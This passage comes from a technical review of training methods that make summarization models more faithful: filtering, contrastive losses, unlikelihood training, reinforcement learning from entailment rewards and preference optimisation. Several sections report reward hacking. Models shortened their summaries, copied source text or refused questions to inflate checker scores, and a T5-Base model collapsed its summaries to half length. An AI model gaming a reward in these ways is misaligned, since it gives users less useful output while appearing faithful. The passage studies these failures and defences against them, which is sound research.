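The amount of data a filter removes depends on its rule. Nan and colleagues' rule removed 34% of XSum, while Flores and Cohan's, which also covers dates and numbers, removed 46%. On Cochrane, dropping every example with an unsupported detail left 245 of 3,568 examples, while deleting only the offending sentences left 3,479. Filtering harms small datasets most. For example, the entailment filter left Scottish Gaelic with 557 examples.

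It is less clear whether the summaries also become less informative. In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), a BART model trained only on XSum examples that passed Goyal and Durrett's checker scored 30.4 on ROUGE-L, compared with 37.1 for ordinary training. Part of that drop may be because the model guesses less. But its score on QuestEval, which compares the summary with the source and also rewards covering more of it, fell from 33.1 to 32.3, so the summaries probably lost some useful content as well.

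Other studies found little or no loss. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) filtered XSum by names without a substantial drop in ROUGE. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) combined several checkers to filter popular datasets and reported that models trained on the filtered data improved in nearly all aspects of quality. Aharoni and colleagues' raters also called more of the filtered model's summaries good, but they were told to reject any inaccurate summary, so a more faithful model would score better on that question even if its summaries conveyed no more. Filtering by name seems to do little harm on a dataset as large as XSum, but stricter filters are riskier.

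### Contrasting good summaries with damaged ones

Filtering shows a model only what to write. Contrastive learning also shows it faulty summaries, and trains it to tell the two apart. CLIFF, the method of Cao and Wang, gives the model two correct summaries of an article, the reference and a paraphrase made by translating it into German and back, along with several faulty ones. The model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and sim(a, b) measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. For correct summaries a and b and faulty summaries n, the extra loss is

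−log [ exp sim(a, b) / (exp sim(a, b) + Σₙ exp sim(a, n)) ].

Suppose the two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and two faulty ones each have a similarity of 0.7 to the first. The loss is then 1.03. If training lowers those two 0.7 similarities to 0, the loss falls to 0.64. CLIFF adds this contrastive loss to the ordinary one, so the model still learns to write the reference.

Some of the faulty summaries were references with swapped names. In others, BART had replaced a name or a relation with new text. One reference about an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" became "found dead in London". The most useful ones on XSum were summaries the model had written itself, in which it gave the first word of a name or number a low probability. A low probability was a fair sign that the model had made the detail up. BART gave a probability of 0.10 to "Manchester City", which was an error,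 but 0.92 to "Wayne", a footballer's first name that was correct though absent from the article. Choosing summaries by low probability therefore does little to discourage true additions, which are unfaithful by the strict definition.

On 100 XSum articles, annotators found CLIFF's summary more factual than an ordinary BART model's in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. They found it more informative in 8.7% and less informative in 13.0%. On CNN/DailyMail, they found it more factual in 20.0% and less factual in 2.3%, and they rated it more informative more often than less informative.

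Cao and Wang used the same faulty summaries for unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every word in them. CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training on QuestEval in 23 of 28 comparisons. Penalising every word may have worked less well because most words in a faulty summary are correct.

### Faithfulness during pre-training

FactPEGASUS, the model for which Wan and Bansal designed their deletion rules, also changes the training that comes before fine-tuning on real summaries. At this stage, its predecessor PEGASUS learned from ordinary web text. A program removed important sentences from a document, and the model learned to write them from what remained. The program measured importance by word overlap with the rest of the document, so it could pick a sentence about a fire in Denver from a text otherwise about a fire in Seattle. FactPEGASUS removes only one sentence, the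 one with the highest sum of its ROUGE score, which measures this overlap, and its score from the factuality checker FactCC, which would reject the Denver sentence.

In the second stage, the model trains on real summaries. The deletion and replacement rules clean the references, so the model can use all the examples. A contrastive loss compares the document with the correct summary and with versions containing swapped names. The developers also insert into each document the marker that stood for the missing sentence in pre-training, so that the new task resembles pre-training.

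Crowd workers judged 39.7% of its XSum summaries factual, compared with 24.7% for BART, 29.3% for CLIFF and 32.0% for a method by Goyal and Durrett that excludes unsupported words from the loss. Its summaries were slightly less informative than BART's (58.7% against 61.3%), but that difference could be due to chance because the comparison used only 100 articles.

Nearly all the improvement came from cleaning the references. Goyal and Durrett's checker found errors in 59.3% of sentences from the model with only the new pre-training, compared with 60.7% for BART. Adding cleaning cut this to 39.0%, and adding the remaining parts cut it to 38.7%. The new pre-training did help before any training on real summaries, lowering the error rate from 43.6% to 38.9%. But without cleaning or the contrastive loss, training on just ten XSum examples made the model less faithful.

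### Marking the hallucinated words

These methods depend on reference summaries or on artificial errors. Both are now much less attractive, because people often prefer a language model's summary to the reference, and artificial errors differ from real ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use neither in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. They had four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chat conversations from SAMSum. GPT-4o then compared each summary with its source, explained its reasoning and listed the exact words that the source did not support.

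This produced 111,897 training summaries, of which 47,678 had at least one marked passage and 64,219 had none. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had errors in 83% of its chat summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B had errors in 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B's faulty chat summaries, only 23% of the tokens were marked, so a method that penalises the whole summary would mostly penalise correct text.

Huang and colleagues tested three ways to use the marks. All three learn from the faithful summaries in the ordinary way, with weight 1 − ε, and give the unfaithful ones weight ε. For a faithful summary, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training share the loss

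−(1 − ε) Σ log p(word), over all its words.

For an unfaithful summary they count only the marked words:

- Gradient ascent: ε Σ log p(word)
- Unlikelihood training: −ε Σ log(1 − p(word))

Both losses fall as a marked word becomes less probable, but only the unlikelihood loss levels off. Leaving out ε, when p drops from 0.5 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the gradient ascent loss goes from −0.69 to −4.6 to −9.2. It has no lower limit, so training can always reduce it by making the word even less probable. The unlikelihood loss goes from 0.69 to 0.01 to 0.0001, which is close to its minimum of 0. The downward push on the raw score from which the model computes p is proportional to 1 − p under gradient ascent and to p under unlikelihood training, so as the word becomes rarer, the push strengthens under gradient ascent and fades out under unlikelihood training.

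Task vector negation works on the weights directly. It trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, and records how far each copy's weights moved from the original. It then computes

new weights = original + (1 − ε) × faithful change − ε × unfaithful change.

The table gives scores from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4o to rate how consistent a summary is with its source on a 5-point scale. The baseline is the same model trained only on the faithful summaries.

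| Model and dataset | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Llama 1B, SAMSum | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Llama 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| Llama 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Llama 8B, SAMSum | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| Llama 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

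Unlikelihood training beat the baseline for all four models on all three datasets, by an average of 0.16 points. Gradient ascent gained only 0.03 points. Task vectors did about as well as unlikelihood training on the 8-billion-parameter model but made the smallest model worse.

Unlikelihood training was also the least sensitive to ε, with consistent gains even at 0.7. Task vectors tolerated moderate values. Gradient ascent helped only at about 0.01, and larger values eventually made the model's text incoherent, as expected when a loss has no lower limit.

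The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o both marked the training data and graded the results. A model could score higher by learning to avoid whatever GPT-4o marks as unfaithful, even when the marks are wrong, and Huang and colleagues did not verify them. AlignScore, a separate checker, also gave unlikelihood training higher scores in all twelve cases, so the improvement is probably not just an artefact of GPT-4o's grading. A third measure, BARTScore, gave mixed results. All three measure faithfulness, so they would not show whether the models became more faithful by leaving information out.

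## Training with rewards and preferences from a checker

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries instead of imitating a fixed set. A program scores each one, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. If the score, or reward, comes from a checker that reads only the source document and the summary, this stage needs no reference summaries, so unsupported names and dates in them do no further damage. However, the model may learn to satisfy the checker even where the checker is wrong.

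### Reinforcement learning from entailment feedback

Roit and colleagues started with their conventionally trained XSum summariser, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. They kept an unchanged copy, the anchor. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a summary of an article by sampling one token at a time.
2. An entailment model estimates the probability that the article entails the summary, and the program compares the model's token probabilities with the anchor's.
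3. The program adjusts the weights so that choices that earned more than expected become more probable. A second network learns to predict the expected reward.

The reward for each token is

(1 − α) · r_NLI + α · r_KL.

The first term, r_NLI, is the logarithm of the entailment probability. It is zero for every token except the one that ends the summary, because the entailment model can only judge a complete text. The second term is

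r_KL = log [ anchor's probability of the token / model's probability of the token ].

It is negative when the model has made a token more probable than the anchor did, so it penalises drifting away from the anchor.

Suppose the entailment model gives a ferry summary with "Thursday" a probability of 0.95 and one with "Tuesday" 0.05. Their r_NLI values are −0.05 and −3.0, so with α = 0.1 the "Thursday" summary's reward is about 2.65 higher before the penalty. If training has made that summary ten times as probable as it was under the anchor, the penalty is only 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23. The penalty matters more for a summary such as "Ferries resume", which the article also entails. If the anchor gives it a probability of one in a million and the new model writes it almost every time, the penalty is 1.38, so the more informative "Thursday" summary gets a higher reward.

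Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2, which stays closer to the anchor and samples less varied summaries. They compared the two versions with filtering and control tags, which used the same entailment model. Q² is a separate checker based on question answering. The last column comes from human ratings of 100 summaries from each method except control tags.

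| Training on XSum | Passed the entailment model (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Average length | Fully supported according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Tagged | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 20.9 | – |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 | 56.6 |

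Reinforcement learning produced much larger gains with the same checker. It raised the human ratings by 29 points, which is too much to be chance, while filtering raised them by four points, which could be chance. One likely reason is that filtering and tags only sort summaries that journalists wrote, while reinforcement learning applies the checker to the model's own mistakes.

Training made the model more faithful. Afterwards, 94.7% of its summaries passed the entailment model, while raters judged 56.6% fully supported. This gap is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit the entailment model's errors, because it was nearly as wide before training (63.9% against 27.3%), when the raters were already much stricter than the entailment model. If every summary that satisfied the raters also passed the entailment model, the share of passing summaries that were fully supported rose from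 about 43% to about 60%. Scores on Q², which was not used in training, also rose. But training could not remove errors that the entailment model did not detect, which were mostly added names, numbers and job titles.

Raters also found that more summaries captured the important information (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and that more were concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%). The drop in ROUGE therefore doesn't indicate worse summaries here.

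Reddit posts left less room for improvement because conventional training already gave a pass rate of 94.1%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 99.4%. A model trained on human comparisons of summaries reached only 94.6%, and its summaries were about ten words longer.

### Dropped details and a collapsed model

To see how the summaries changed during training, Roit and colleagues saved the α = 0.2 version's summaries of 200 articles every 4,000 steps. They then examined 60 cases in which the entailment model's result changed between consecutive summaries of the same article, usually from fail to pass.

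In 27 of the 60 summaries, the model dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a cause. For example, it cut "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a summary about the arrest of two people. In 13, it replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. It changed the main claim in 16 and swapped one person or thing for another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

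Dropping a detail is the right correction if the article doesn't support it. But an entailment reward doesn't increase when a summary includes another supported detail, and each added detail could be an error that lowers the reward. Only the anchor discourages summaries with less and less detail.

The anchor did not stop T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, from reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way its designers did not want. When trained with the same settings as the larger models, the model produced summaries that shrank to half the length of the references while its entailment score rose. Summaries from the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed little in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at satisfying both parts of the reward, and that a larger anchor penalizes uninformative summaries more strongly because it gives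 them a lower probability. They also obtained a usable T5-Base model. Raters found 38.3% of its summaries fully supported, compared with 28.3% for CLIFF, the contrastive method.

### How direct preference optimisation works

Reinforcement learning is complicated to run, since the model must keep generating summaries during training and other networks must score them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for a document x with a chosen summary y_w and a rejected summary y_l as

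−log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here p is the probability under the model in training and p_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, which does the same job as the anchor.

When training starts, the two models are identical, both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the "Thursday" summary and halves that of the "Tuesday" one. With β = 0.5, the expression inside σ becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly influence its parameters the most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting of pairs, the model's text could degenerate.

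The formula comes from the same goal as reinforcement learning with an anchor, namely to earn a high reward r without moving far from the starting model. The best possible model for that goal gives each summary a probability proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β). Solving for the reward gives

r = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

Subtracting the rewards of two summaries of the same document cancels the last term. DPO makes the standard assumption that a judge prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The model's own probabilities therefore replace a separate reward model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

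DPO trains a model to reproduce whatever distinguishes the chosen summaries from the rejected ones, which may be length or style rather than faithfulness. Human preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness because people weigh many qualities at once and often overlook errors. When Ye and colleagues tested models trained on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J's AlignScore had fallen from 89.6 to 81.5 and BART's from 84.9 to 73.1. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make pairs automatically, such as pairing a summary with its corrected version.

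### Pairs that need no checker

The simplest method relies on beam search usually giving more faithful summaries than random sampling. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) have one model summarise a document both ways, then always mark the beam search summary as chosen and the sampled one as rejected.

This raised GPT-J's AlignScore on Reddit posts from 89.2 to 91.6, while DPO on human preferences lowered it to 88.1. On XSum, three models gained only 1.3 to 2.3 points, but BART rose from 61.9 to 66.4. BART reached 68.9 when the chosen summaries came from Wan and colleagues' lookahead method. That is slightly above the 67.8 lookahead scored when used to generate summaries directly, and the trained model doesn't need lookahead's slow search.

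Choi and colleagues sampled the rejected summaries for GPT-J so randomly that they were extremely bad, with an average AlignScore of 24.7. Training collapsed when the researchers replaced these with summaries made by taking the most probable token each time, which resemble beam search summaries. AlignScore fell to 52.0 and ROUGE-L fell from 26.7 to 0.9, so the output had almost no words in common with the references. Repeating the successful version for several rounds caused a milder problem, in which the model increasingly copied sentences from the source.

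In a human comparison on 100 posts, the method won 51% of the time against DPO on human preferences. This is weak evidence about which is better, because the researchers picked 50 posts where their method had the higher AlignScore and 50 where the other did. More usefully, people's judgments matched AlignScore in 69 of the 100 cases.

### Near-identical pairs and two weak checkers

Ye and colleagues found a way to train models on similar summaries. For each article, they paired the best beam search summary with either the second-best or one made by choosing the most probable token at each step. These pairs often differ by only a few words, so style and structure can't explain the preference.

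Two checkers that need little compute then rank the summaries by faithfulness. SummaC uses an entailment model, and SBERTScore measures how close in meaning each summary sentence is to the most similar source sentence. If their rankings differ, the pair is discarded, which happened for 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

The table shows the better of the two pairings. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o mini preferred the model after DPO to the model before it, based on overall quality across 500 documents. BART and GPT-J had already been trained on reference summaries, while Llama and DeepSeek had no earlier training for these datasets.

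| Model and dataset | AlignScore before DPO | AlignScore after DPO | Preferred for overall quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J, XSum | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, XSum | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, XSum | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0 |
| BART, Reddit | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2 |
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4 |
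| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, Reddit | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8 |

BART improved so much on XSum that it slightly overtook the untuned Llama. The newer models had less to gain. Ye and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek gained least because the checkers scored only its final summary, not errors in the reasoning it wrote first. AlignScore may miss some of the same errors as SummaC, but FactCC scores also rose in every case.

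The quality ratings are less encouraging. With 500 documents, a result below about 46% is unlikely to be chance, and five of the eight results are below that. GPT-4o mini's explanations for its choices mostly cited the greater detail in the other summaries. Ye and colleagues consider many of those details unnecessary, and one model's ratings are not decisive. Still, the prompt they gave it asked for the most important points without irrelevant detail, and for the more faithful summary if neither was good. The new models' summaries seem to have lost some content along with the errors, as in the flips that Roit and colleagues examined.

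Accurate labels matter more when the summaries in a pair are similar. Training on BART's pairs of near-identical XSum summaries gave an AlignScore of 71.4 when the pairs were labeled with SBERTScore alone, 79.7 with SummaC alone, and 78.5 with both but no disagreement filter. Adding the filter raised the score to 86.6. The filter helped in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing, but it lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J on Reddit posts.

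BART scored only 62.0 or 36.3 when trained on the same similar pairs with the beam search summary always labeled as better, as in Choi and colleagues' method. That rule is often wrong when the two summaries are nearly identical. When Ye and colleagues used their checkers to label pairs of beam search and sampled summaries, BART reached only 72.0. Those pairs were probably too easy to teach it much.

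### Pairs made by injecting errors

A third way to get a rejected summary is to damage a good one, much as researchers did to train the early correctors. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) use a language model to replace names and other entities with false values, then to paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported information. The original summary is the chosen one. Unlike the methods of Choi and Ye, this method needs good reference summaries.

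They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and used GPT-4o to measure the share of each summary's statements that the source supported. In the table, "supervised training" means ordinary training on the good summaries alone.

| Parameters | Before training | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
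| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO clearly beat supervised training only for the smallest model, and the advantage was gone at 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost no room to improve on this measure. DPO also made the smallest model's summaries slightly more complete, so the improvement did not come just from including less information.

The kind of damage mattered too. With false names alone, the smallest model scored 0.71, no better than with supervised training. Adding unsupported information to about one sentence raised the score to 0.77, but also including heavily rewritten summaries lowered it to 0.74. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavily damaged summaries teach the model to recognise the style of the good ones. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one didn't help either. The smallest model scored 0.73 or 0.74 with the three ways of doing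 this.

### Keeping the amount of information equal

Shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors, so a checker will often choose the shorter summary, and a model trained on those choices with DPO will learn to write less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which studies question answering, warns that DPO leads to much shorter answers for this reason. The paper's remedy is to pair responses only if their lengths differ by no more than about 10%.

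Equal length doesn't guarantee equal content, because a summary can fill the space with vague statements. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, therefore count claims. Their method, VERI-DPO, trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise hospital stays. The model writes eight candidates for each set of records, and a checker labels every claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The main part of a candidate's score is

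supported − 3 × contradicted − 0.5 × not addressed + 0.25 × total claims, counting at most 12.

The full formula also subtracts points for repetition and for comments about the task. A summary with eight supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 8 − 6 + 2.5 = 4.5. A vague summary with only three claims, all supported, scores lower, at 3.75. The method also discards any pair whose summaries differ by more than six claims.

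The checker is poor at judging individual claims. When it confidently flagged a contradiction in development data, it was right only about 29% of the time, although this was still 3.6 times the rate of contradictions among claims in general. VERI-DPO therefore uses only pairs with a large contrast between the two summaries. On average, the checker labelled 4.8 claims as contradicted in each rejected summary and 0.5 in each chosen one.

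After the model was trained on 1,513 such pairs, its rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the same checker, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The second result is more credible because GPT-4o was not used to choose the pairs. In 100 blind comparisons, two domain researchers preferred the trained model for factual faithfulness 56 times and the original 18 times.

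### Reward hacking by copying

The clearest study of reward hacking, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), covers long answers written from retrieved documents, not summaries. It rewarded models for the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the documents, and the same reward could also be used to train a summariser.

They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every word in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

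A model can earn this reward by copying, because a sentence taken from the documents is almost always supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, then

reward = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

Suppose 97% of the sentences a model copies are supported, as are 90% of the sentences it writes itself. If the model goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying all of them, its reward rises from 0.93 to 0.97, even though it hasn't become any better at writing faithful sentences.

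The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. An empty sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone. Exact match measures how often the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
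| GRPO with an anchor penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the model copied more, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and became much less useful. Of the usual defences, an anchor penalty like the one Roit and colleagues used kept copying level but more than doubled refusals, and a penalty for copying led the model to refuse most questions. DPO also increased copying, though less than plain GRPO.

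Roit and colleagues' large model had shown only a mild version of this. Its summaries became about four words shorter, and the share of their words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the model did not start copying long passages. It had only one sentence to write, so it had less room to pad or cut.

### Giving credit for each sentence

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called Authored-Sentence Credit, which gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

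- The model wrote it. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words from the documents.
- It says something that the question alone does not support.
- The checker gives a probability p above 0.5 that the documents support it.

A sentence that passes every test gets a credit of 1 − log p / log 0.5, which is 0.85 when p is 0.9 and 0.26 when p is 0.6. The credit therefore rises with the checker's confidence. A sentence that fails any test gets zero.

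The second change is to compare sentences instead of whole answers. Ordinary GRPO rewards a copied sentence if the rest of the answer scores well. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, GRPO made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, close to the 75.5% for well-supported sentences the model had written itself. The new method subtracts the average credit of all sentences in the group from each sentence's credit, so the reward never makes a copied, empty or unsupported sentence more likely.

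Pham and colleagues tested four models on five datasets. In the median case, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46%. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

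The answers were not clearly better overall. Two language model judges rated them about equal to the originals. People preferred them in 22 of 75 comparisons and the originals in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower refusal rate is also a drawback when the documents don't contain the answer. The copying test only matches exact words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

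Applying this to summaries would take some adjustment. The test for empty sentences uses a question, which summaries usually don't have. Comparing individual sentences would make no difference for one-sentence summaries like XSum's, though it could help with longer ones.

### Rewards for more than faithfulness

Another way to discourage short or empty summaries is to reward qualities besides faithfulness. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines four scores in GRPO for summaries of conversations. Three compare the summary with a reference on word overlap, meaning and length. The fourth comes from a reward model that learned from GPT-4 and weights coverage of key information at 40%, correct inference at 30%, faithfulness at 20% and conciseness at 10%.

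Adding the fourth score raised the faithfulness of a Qwen3 model on chat conversations from 0.685 to 0.835, measured by a separate detector that checks each claim. The human-written summaries scored 0.755. ROUGE-1 fell by only one point. Faithfulness clearly improved here despite the larger weight on coverage, but the method again depends on reference summaries.

When the reward is the sum of the scores, good writing can make up for a hallucination. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving points for writing only if its reward model finds no hallucination. A summary that passes this check gets 1 point plus its writing score. Any other summary gets minus the share of its text that the reward model marked. If the two injured passengers take up a quarter of a ferry summary, it gets −0.25 however well it is written.

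For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut the rate of hallucinated summaries by over 85% and improved creative writing. It gave fewer hallucinated summaries than adding the two scores did, but a lower creative-writing score. However, Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and measured hallucinations with the reward model they had used in training. On summaries with human labels, that model had detected only 61% of those containing a hallucination.

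## Correction and training compared on the same task

Studies usually compare one corrector with another, or a model before and after training. Only a few apply both correction and training to the same summariser and the same documents, and some of those combine the two by using the corrected or selected summaries as training data.

### Filtered training against a corrector

Fabbri and colleagues, who developed CompEdit, which corrects summaries by deleting text, also trained a BART summariser only on XSum references whose named entities all appear in the article. The table compares this model with ordinary BART, before and after CompEdit edited its summaries. Entity recall is the percentage of the reference's entities that appear in the summary. For the last row, the researchers first removed unsupported entities from the references.

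| Measure | Ordinary BART | Filtered BART | Ordinary BART, then CompEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | 61.6 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| Question-answering score | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Entity recall | 55.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.2 | 41.1 | 43.5 |
| ROUGE-1, cleaned references | 43.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

The two methods are almost level on faithfulness, but the edited summaries stay closer to the references. The filtered model's ROUGE is more than two points lower even when names missing from the article are not counted (last row), which suggests that omitting those names doesn't fully explain the gap. The model seems to have also lost some supported content, or at least some of the references' wording.

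The likely reason is the size of the training set. The filter left about 52,000 of XSum's 204,000 training examples. Nan and colleagues' milder filter kept about two-thirds of the full set and barely lowered ROUGE, so CompEdit may have been compared with a weak baseline. CompEdit was also trained on the 52,000 clean references, but the summariser it corrected was trained on the full set, so the correction approach used the clean data without discarding the rest.

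On CNN/DailyMail, filtering slightly lowered entity precision, from 98.5 to 97.6, while CompEdit raised it to 99.1. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that losing training data outweighed any benefit of filtering, because the references were already mostly sound. But their ordinary BART for this dataset was a publicly released model, so other differences in training could also explain such a small gap.

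Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization*, found instead that correcting BART's summaries generally worked less well than training on filtered data, because a corrector is limited by the summary it starts from. Their filter used three checkers instead of a search for names, so it could also reject references that misstate an event. Their corrector, FactCloze, blanks out names and refills them from left to right, like one version of SpanFact, but also covers other noun phrases. To avoid changing correct words, it first tests each phrase separately and leaves it alone if the model's answer matches the original.

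### Refined summaries as preference pairs

The strongest result for training comes from hospital records. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Llama-3.1-8B turns a doctor's account of a hospital stay into a summary for the patient, then revises the passages that a hallucination detector marks. The team then trains the model with DPO, using each revision as the chosen summary and its first draft as the rejected one. The trained model writes its summary in one pass, without the detector.

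The team tried two detectors. One, a program called MedCat, links medical terms in the source and the summary to standard medical vocabularies and flags the ones that don't match. The other is a language model with a prompt based on clinical annotation guidelines. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced a summary counted its hallucinations and rated its quality (higher is better).

| Method | Hallucinations | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
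|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Training on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Refinement, no detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.20 |
| Refinement with MedCat | 25 | 4.08 | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Refinement with prompted detector | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on pairs refined with MedCat | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

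The fairest comparison is between the two methods that used MedCat, where refinement left 25 hallucinations and training left 15. A model can become more faithful than the summaries it learned from because DPO uses the differences between the summaries in each pair. Even when a corrector fixes only some of the errors in each draft, training on those pairs can still lead the model to make fewer errors.

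The refinement prompt also told the model to add any important symptoms, procedures or medications missing from the draft. Without a detector, refinement raised relevance by almost a full point but did not reduce hallucinations, perhaps because each added fact could introduce a mistake. The DPO model kept most of the gain in relevance, so its improvement in faithfulness did not come just from saying less. Its summaries were less fluent than the refined ones, but no less fluent than the original model's.

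These totals are small. The test set from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 hospital stays, so each total probably represents 20 summaries. If every hallucination were an independent event, two equally good methods would produce totals as far apart as 25 and 15 about one time in seven. The chance of a gap at least as large as the one between prompting and the better refinement method (29 and 22) would be about 40%, and between prompting and DPO (29 and 15) about 5%. Only the harm from training on clinicians' summaries is clear from the counts alone.

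Even these estimates probably understate the uncertainty, because errors tend to cluster in a few bad summaries. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model on the same 20 stays, it averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary with a standard deviation of 2.39. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.6. The DPO result also comes from the version that the team labels its best, which somewhat favours DPO.

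DPO also reduced hallucinations in two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B, according to a single clinician. Across all three models, the total fell from 70 to 41, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the training works, but there were no refinement results for the smaller models to compare it with. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. Gemma with a plain prompt had as few hallucinations as the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama, and GPT-5 had 36.

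### Correcting the references by hand

The 57 hallucinations after ordinary training are not fair evidence against training in general, because clinicians' summaries, like XSum's references, often include details that are missing from the source. Hegselmann and colleagues tested the effect of correcting the references before training. Two medical students marked the hallucinations in 100 doctor-written summaries, and the researchers removed or replaced the marked text.

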